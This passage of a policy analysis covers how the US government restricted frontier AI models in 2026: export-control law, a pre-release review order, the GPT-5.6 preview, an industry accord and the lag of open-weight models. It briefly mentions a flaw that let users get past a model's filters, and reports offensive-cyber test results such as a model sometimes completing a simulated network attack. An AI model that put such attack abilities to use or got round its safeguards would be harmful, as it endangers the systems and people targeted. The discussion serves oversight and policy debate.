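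The department could have argued instead that a particular answer is an export. If Mythos 5 gave someone in Moscow the information needed to build controlled attack software, that information would have left the country. But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and it did not specify which controlled items the answers would help to produce. It also applied before anyone had asked for anything, and the bureau's own view is that potential access does not count as an export.

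Under the rules in force in June, the order was therefore probably legally sound for foreign employees who handled the weights, but doubtful for ordinary customers. But Rozenshtein points out that the restriction on employees could have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

The regulations also exempt published software, which section 734.7 describes as software available to the public without restrictions on passing it further, and BIS has no jurisdiction over exempt items. The exemption fits Anthropic's case badly, though the Harvard essay considers it a plausible defense. Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but never offered copies of it, and it offered Mythos 5 to only a few partners. The exemption fits open-weight models far better, so it gives more protection to a developer that publishes a model and loses control of it than to one that keeps the weights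 private and filters the answers.

### A military-intelligence rule applied to everyone

Even if answering a request is an export, the department still needed a rule that allowed it to restrict this one. Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in a listed country. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela, and the rule names an agency in each, such as Russia's GRU. It applies to those agencies wherever their staff are, including an officer working from Paris.

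The next table compares the people whom the rule is about with the people whom the order covered.

| Person | Concern of section 744.22? | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|---|
| GRU officer with a false identity | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese civilian spy | No, other rules cover civilian agencies | Yes |
| Russian ransomware gang | Only if it might pass access to military intelligence | Yes |
| Canadian programmer in Toronto | Same | Yes |
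| British engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco | Same | Yes |
| American criminal | Same | No |

The department can justify the extra breadth by the risk of diversion, which the rule mentions. A spy can pose as a Canadian to open an account, and a provider that cannot check nationality would not detect this. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some basis in public evidence. But a spy can also pose as an American, and the order did not cover Americans. The same reasoning would also justify a worldwide ban on any useful product sold online, so the rule's list of countries and agencies would no longer limit what the department can restrict.

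Section 4817 is broader about who may pose a threat but requires more of the government before it acts. It sets up a process in which several departments identify emerging technologies, weigh whether controls would work and how they would affect American developers, and invite public comment. The Commerce Secretary then controls the "technology identified", and may start with interim measures such as informing one company that it needs a licence. On the most natural reading, a letter can replace the detailed regulations but not the earlier step of identifying the technology.

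At the July hearing, Kessler said that an "is informed" letter did not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether anyone had identified these models, or AI models in general, through the process in section 4817. The Commerce Department could point to a 2018 notice seeking comment on possible emerging technologies, including AI, but that notice covered AI as a broad category and did not settle which systems to control.

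Section 4817 also requires the Secretary, when he sets the level of control, to consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. Treating Canada and China alike fits poorly with that requirement. The law says he need not require a licence for finished products that a company generally sells to its customers. Fable 5 matches that description well, but the provision does not forbid him to require one.

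Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built Fable 5 into its product and employed programmers in Canada. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that its complaint argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion also accused the government of exceeding the export act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Congress has exempted most decisions under that act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution, not just that they reasoned badly. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped its suit after access returned, so the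 legal question stayed open.

### Free speech, fair process and the need for speed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues that restricting a language model restricts speech. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers computer code. Hoefer thinks those disputes settled that the government can control intangible code. The two views are compatible, because courts can treat code as speech and still accept a narrow restriction for a strong reason.

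The June order was broad enough to stop a foreign novelist from getting help with a chapter as well as a foreign hacker from looking for flaws. The episode ended when Anthropic tightened one filter, which suggests a narrower remedy existed all along. The department can reply that the filter took about two weeks to build and test, and that someone had to decide what to do in the meantime. A free-speech claim would have to rest mainly on the rights of Americans and of foreigners in the country, since the Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

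The Berman Amendment, part of the law on economic emergencies, bars the President from blocking trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Section 4817, on which Lutnick relied, bars the Secretary from controlling technology described in the section that contains the amendment, although the Harvard essay describes the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack. It is uncertain whether Fable 5 qualifies for the exemption, because Treasury officials have traditionally applied it to works that already exist, and a model writes its answers only after users ask for them.

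EFF also doubts the government's motives. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes the lawsuits that followed. In August a federal judge struck down one of the department's designations, ruling that it violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. In September an appeals court upheld a separate designation made under another law.

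Those rulings do not show that the export order was also a punishment. Two facts suggest it was. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to use export controls against other models with similar abilities. Two others suggest it wasn't. OpenAI also held back GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, and the Commerce Department lifted the order within three weeks. The government still treated OpenAI more gently, with a request rather than an order carrying criminal penalties, but Sacks says Anthropic had turned down a request first.

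The objection about fair process applies whatever the government's motive. Anthropic received no written evidence, no hearing before the order took effect, and no statement of what would end it. Days earlier, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an independent assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. On 12 June, Anthropic similarly called for a process set out in law by Congress.

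Defenders of the order say that ordinary procedure would have been too slow. In Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because officials stop the possible export first and settle the technical dispute later. Hoefer explains that waiting can be harmful because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. American law has long accepted this kind of reasoning. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize food its inspectors thought was rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards.

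That precedent supports acting first, provided that a fair hearing follows. Anthropic got private talks with the same department that had issued the order, and its formal alternative was to apply for a licence, which officials would refuse by default. The secrecy is harder to defend than the speed. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, contained no technical details that could have helped an attacker, so the department could have published it on the first day and kept the Amazon report confidential.

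A published standard would also have to define what counts as a danger. Hoefer distinguishes between testing whether a model gives an adversary more than other tools already do and testing only whether it has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first test, since weaker models could match what the flaw had exposed. The second would cover nearly every frontier model, but officials could apply it without knowing what every other model can do. Hoefer expects agencies to lean towards the second test for that reason.

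Anthropic's comparison may also not have addressed the officials' concern. It showed that one flaw had revealed little, but Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind filters, so a worse flaw could have exposed abilities that no public model then offered. The risk depended on how likely such a flaw was, and tests of the known flaw provided little evidence of that. Anthropic's stronger evidence was that thousands of hours of testing before the launch had not found a general way around the safeguards.

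### Other powers the government could use

The simplest fix would be to put frontier models on the list of controlled items. The Biden administration tried a version of this in January 2025 with a rule on model weights, which the Trump administration dropped that May. Mayer Brown suggests a holding category for items that BIS has not yet classified. BIS could then publish the technical threshold for control, and every developer would know whether it applied to its models. A listing would treat companies more equally than a private letter, but it would not settle whether remote use is an export.

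Emergency sanctions would deal with that doubt better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. If the President declared an emergency or relied on an existing one, sanctions could stop a company from serving particular countries or people, but the Berman Amendment would limit them. According to the Harvard essay, this would be an even weaker legal basis for the June order, partly because the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

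The President could also place a model on the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and military services and carries stricter rules than the civilian list. Section 4817 expressly leaves this power intact. Encryption software was on the Munitions List until 1996. Listing might suit a model that a company had trained for warfare, but it would fit poorly for one that also helps children with homework, and it would mainly restrict foreigners.

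The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies put defence contracts ahead of other orders, and direct materials, services and facilities to defence needs. A President could use it to give the armed forces priority access to Anthropic's servers or to new chips. Because computing capacity is already short, this could make public customers wait longer, even without a ban on the model.

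The act is a poor tool for keeping a model from the public outright. The President can use it to control how a material reaches the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise cause real hardship in that market. Chips might meet this test. A finished model hardly could, because copying its weights costs almost nothing and one customer's use does not deplete it. The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in a 2023 order requiring developers to report on their largest training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it every few years.

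Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret and can hold back the patent if a defence agency finds that disclosure would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. Several thousand are in force, some of them on inventions that private companies made without government money. An inventor who breaks an order can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison. Owners can claim compensation for losses an order causes.

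A secrecy order could therefore block disclosure of a new training method or chip design that a laboratory had tried to patent. It would not cover a method that the laboratory kept as a trade secret, or the model's weights, which a patent application does not need to include. It also might not stop a company from selling a model built with a method under the order, as long as the model's answers did not disclose the method.

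The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the government its strongest control over privately produced knowledge. It defines "Restricted Data" as information on the design and production of nuclear weapons and on the making and use of nuclear fuel material. Such information is secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen with no access to government files, until the government releases it. The law applies to Americans at home as well as to foreigners. If a model worked out a new bomb design, the design could be secret immediately, and the developer could break the law by letting users have it. Officials could use the law to demand strict filters on nuclear questions. They could not use it to withhold a model for its hacking ability, and they would have little reason to use it against a model that refused nuclear questions.

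In 1979 the government used the act to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication for about six months. The government dropped the case because others had published similar information in the meantime, and the magazine printed the article.

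## Government review before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show their strongest models to the government before releasing them. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot impose new duties on companies unless Congress has already given the President that power. This one describes its review as voluntary, but the companies, their critics and the White House have disagreed since June about whether a developer can decline in practice.

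### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not include a figure for the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's secret networks, decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the agency that defends civilian government networks.

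The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies;
2. give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's secrets;
3. work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The order sets no timetable for general release. The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before the public gets it. Even if the review finished on time, the public could wait months while the partners used the model. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

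Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. But section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged, including the export powers that the Commerce Department used ten days later. Section 5(c) gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 40 days or rejected a partner for a bad reason.

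To widen access, the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Government testing predated the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major models before and after release. In May the department signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order added a secret threshold, put an intelligence agency in charge of applying it, and gave officials a role in choosing early customers.

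Some officials had wanted stricter review. Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. In May, Trump withdrew an earlier draft of the order hours before the signing ceremony because of concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

In late June, before the agencies had finished the framework, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

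OpenAI had planned to open GPT‑5.6 Sol to everyone, but on 26 June it gave access to only about 20 partners. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report a softer description from the company, in which it shared names and officials gave feedback. In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The difference matters because approval would let the government veto a customer, and feedback might not. OpenAI did not name the partners, and outsiders do not know whether officials turned anyone down.

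Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders. In OpenAI's own tests, the model did not reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber danger. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

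CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the administration had cleared anything: "No such permission is required or granted". The official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

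On launch day Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He described the talks as collaborative and said government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". He did not say what the changes were. They may have made the model safer, or they may have been minor concessions that let both sides finish, so the public cannot judge whether the 13 days were worth it.

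In mid-July the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information on software flaws. CNBC reported that it would also decide which partners could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the White House again said that it did not approve model releases. The executive order makes the clearinghouse responsible for coordinating the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, and does not mention choosing customers. By October, Anthropic's published terms gave the government a joint say only over new applicants for the company's most permissive cyber access level. These terms suggest that the government did not fully carry out the plan CNBC's sources described, if it was ever that broad.

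### The framework nobody published

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but would not describe its contents. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies went over it with officials the next day, and the companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. Others, including allied governments, did not know who could become a trusted partner or whether a foreign government could qualify.

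Public information about the review's scope comes mostly from unnamed sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the review would not apply to open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes a clause under which nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. Nobody can take back published weights, so a review before release could do the most good for the open models that the framework leaves out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Another source said that a voluntary scheme relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which China does not care about.

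*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a left-right coalition wanted the White House to publish the framework. The White House had not done so by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers and who may read it among the unsettled questions. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a report that officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the executive order into effect.

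### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Each company undertook to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that watch a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
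- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no legal force, sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not specify what the auditors must test. None of the four layers gives the government a say in whether a model is released. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, which already had the power to stop a release.

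Officials and the six companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. In October the President created a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February.

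### Licensing in all but name?

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, says the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only", while the White House says companies don't need permission. They disagree partly about what counts as a licence.

In a typical licensing system, such as the one for driving, the government publishes a standard, an examiner applies it and can fail a candidate, and the police can punish people who drive without a licence. The table applies these parts to the review of AI models.

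| Part of a licence | In the executive order | In the GPT-5.6 case |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A secret threshold for which models qualify, but none for which models pass | Agencies were still working on the threshold |
| Reviewer | The NSA director decides which models qualify | CAISI ran tests, and the Commerce and Treasury secretaries took part in talks |
| Power to refuse | Section 3(c) authorises no mandatory licence | OpenAI delayed its launch and officials vetted its early customers |
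| Penalty | None | None announced, though the Commerce Department had threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties two weeks earlier |

There is a reviewer, but the standard for review is incomplete. The order provides a way to identify powerful models but sets no test they must meet before public release, so a developer can learn that its model qualifies without learning what would make it safe enough to sell.

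The dispute is therefore about the power to refuse a release and the penalty, neither of which the order provides. In June, however, the government restricted two companies' models by other means. Anthropic, which Sacks says had refused a request, lost its models for about 18 days. OpenAI agreed to a request and launched 13 days late. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Any developer could reach the same conclusion, even if no official repeated the threat.

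The Commerce Department's threat relied on an interpretation of export law that no court has tested and that fits ordinary customers badly. According to a separate analysis in Just Security, courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without plausible backing in a statute. But a developer would have to sue first and could lose customers to competitors while it waited, so even a weak legal power can work.

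There is less evidence about later releases. OpenAI and Anthropic put stronger models on general sale between August and November, and presented the delays they announced that autumn as their own decisions. The government may have asked for nothing, or it may have asked for changes that the companies agreed to before launch. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell which.

In June and July, the administration had much of the practical power of a licensing authority over two companies, though no law created or limited that power. It is less clear that this has continued, so calling the whole arrangement a licence overstates what is known. But the White House's statement that decisions "rest entirely with the companies" does not fit what happened to GPT-5.6.

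### What critics object to

Some critics say the order is too weak. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is not enough to find the risks. It adds that the order provides no new money and does not make clear who will do the technical work. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems would also create an attractive target for spies.

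Others think officials have too much discretion. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but argues that developers should be able to predict, before they finish training, whether a review will apply. She points out that export rules for encryption and chips have long used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. In the GPT-5.6 case, nobody had defined when the 30-day limit starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when it runs out.

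Secret rules can favour large companies even if officials mean to be fair. Companies that have read the framework can plan around it, while a start-up may not find out what officials want until it has spent its money. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations got early access to restricted models, with no published criteria for choosing those organisations. A security firm with early access can offer clients something its rivals can't.

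The Center for American Progress worries about deliberate favouritism. It imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a company in which the President's family has invested. The Center offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the cases matter for the design of the process because people outside it would probably not notice such favouritism.

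The order also gives companies no right to appeal an unfavorable decision. According to Spencer Fane, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August demanding answers.

### The case for an informal process

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defends the framework as a flexible way for companies and the government to share information. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* quotes him as saying that formal regulation would harm the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. Although 48 hours is an exaggeration, regulation could struggle to keep up, since new federal rules usually take months or years and GPT-5.6 went from preview to public sale in less than two weeks. If the scheme really is voluntary, a company can also leave it more easily than it can get Congress to repeal a bad law.

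Secrecy also has a security purpose, because a published test would show attackers where to look and let a developer train its model to appear weak on the questions. But neither risk justifies hiding the time limit, the rules for choosing partners or the fact that a review took place. De Mooy's encryption example suggests that a government can publish a threshold without publishing its methods.

A Semafor columnist offers a different defence, arguing that frontier model testing is so immature that the government does not yet have much to hide. That makes a sinister explanation less likely, but it also weakens the argument that publication would help adversaries. It leaves unclear what officials are relying on when they ask a company to wait.

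Some people who dislike regulation dislike informal review just as much. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, Sacks wrote that America would lose the AI race "if we bog ourselves down", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. His objection applies as much to a fair and open review as to a secret one, because either can delay a launch.

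### Proposals to change the system

De Mooy would keep the review but set a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government used a specific legal power to stop it. Officials would have to choose one of five outcomes and explain it in writing:

- release;
- release with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a delay of fixed length while they gather more evidence;
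- a restriction under a named law.

Developers could appeal to a different authority, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided.

Releasing models by default would prevent officials from delaying a release simply by doing nothing. But the default is safe only if the government has a sound legal way to block a dangerous model, and the June export order showed how uncertain the government's current powers are. De Mooy's proposal would therefore work best with a new law, although the executive branch could adopt much of it without one.

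She also discusses what a published threshold should measure. Earlier American rules and proposals set it at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations during training, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. Developers can calculate this figure before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. More efficient training can produce the same abilities with less computation, and a small amount of further training can add dangerous ones without crossing the threshold. She would use a published figure only to decide which models to test for what they can do.

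Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) focuses on the NSA director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently. The standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the work they do, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers, so they could catch technical errors with little risk of industry pressure. But they depend on Defense Department contracts, so they would be a weaker check on political pressure from the government.

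The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The same limits would apply whichever law the President invoked, so an administration could not avoid them by going back to export controls.

Several bills cover parts of the problem:

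| Bill | What it would do | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In a new version, expand reports of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting it and may proceed without her Republican co-author |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier models | Discussion draft in July |
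| AI Incident Reporting Act | Make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents | Proposed by August |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act | Require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment | Introduced, not law in July |

These provisions mostly require companies to test, report or submit to audits, rather than letting officials stop a release. The Center for American Progress also names the FRONTIER Act and an AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with restrictions on models. In November a business group, the Leadership Now Project, called for the government to have authority to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

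Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January they can hold hearings and demand documents, which may be the quickest way for the public to learn what the framework contains. Passing a law that limits the President's discretion would be harder, since those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Some Republicans may help, as two Democrats and a Republican lead a new House caucus on AI safety. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from their own committees.

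## Foreign users, rival models and whether limits hold

A company or government can withhold only the models it controls, so the effect of a limit depends on how soon someone else offers a comparable model. A rival closed model may come out within weeks, as GPT-5.5 did after Mythos Preview, but its developer can still filter it, close accounts and give way to pressure from Washington. None of this is possible with weights that are already on other people's machines. For anyone able to run an open-weight model, a restriction therefore lasts only until one catches up with the restricted model.

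### How far behind open models are

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the day a closed model first reached a given level of ability and the day a model that matched it could be downloaded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. It counts the days from when the first closed model with an equal or higher score went on sale to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights were published on 4 November 2026. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

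These figures are from release day, when an open model compares most favourably with its rivals. A month later Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models, but by then 93 days had passed since a model first reached its level of ability.

Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. In October it applied a version of the index to hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some scores rest on only a few tests.

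AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test on Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it matched closed models four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack alone, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. CAISI, the American testing unit, put DeepSeek V4 further behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

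| What the tests measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Progress Index) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| General ability (Progress Index) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| General ability (Epoch AI's index) | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
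| Hacking (Epoch AI's index) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the longer figure is probably closer to what a customer with an unusual problem would notice. AISI's figures may overstate the gap, since its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

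### How near Kimi K3 came

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models. Moonshot itself claimed less. Its launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), concedes that the model trails both American ones overall, and its own benchmark table shows a mixed result:

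| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| SWE Marathon (very long programming jobs) | 42 | 35 | 39 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind. Ninety-five days before 27 July was 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. So K3 had roughly caught up with what the public could buy in spring, but it was still behind Fable 5, which came out in June.

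The gap was wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. The best American models, with their safeguards off, ran their own code on the target in about 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 never did. On the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

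But K3 completed that attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. In April only a restricted model had completed the attack, but by the end of July anyone with enough hardware could download a model that sometimes completed it.

### Thirty days, six months, two years

A 30-day limit, the length of the review in Executive Order 14409, is shorter than every lag in the first table. No open model would have caught up in that time, so the only competition would have come from other closed models.

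How well a six-month limit works depends on the ability. For general work, the Progress Index and Epoch AI's index suggest that an open model would match the withheld one after two to four months. After that, the limit would mostly inconvenience people who preferred the American product. CAISI's measure and the private benchmarks put the lag at eight to ten months, in which case the limit would end before an open model caught up. For hacking, the lag is about six months. In mid-October, more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 still scored five points below it on Epoch AI's cyber index.

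A two-year limit would outlast the lag on any of these measures by more than a year. By then, even a home computer might run a model as capable as the withheld one, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. The limit could still keep customers from using one company's model, but it could not stop people from getting the same capabilities elsewhere.

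All these lags come from a period in which developers sold most of their best models. Nobody can distil a model they cannot query. The House Homeland Security Committee repeats a White House statement that Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale. If distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' speed, withholding a model would lengthen the lag, though nobody has measured by how much. Six months of secrecy might then delay those companies by more than six months.

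Decisions in China may also reduce the supply of open models. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. It is risky to base policy on the assumption that open models will stay far behind, or that Chinese companies will always give their best models away.

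### Who can run a model this large

K3 is free to download, but running it requires expensive hardware. Moonshot stores each parameter in half a byte, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill five of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 18 of the older H100s. At $25,000 each, the H100s would cost $450,000 before servers, electricity or memory for users' conversations. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips, because a large group serves each request more cheaply. Renting a rack of 72 costs about $6,900 a day at the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

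A household cannot own such a machine. A university department could rent one for a week, and so could a criminal gang, using the money from one successful theft. Most people who use K3 will instead buy tokens from a hosting company, which can refuse customers or add filters. But a customer refused by one host can try another, perhaps in another country, which is not possible with Fable 5.

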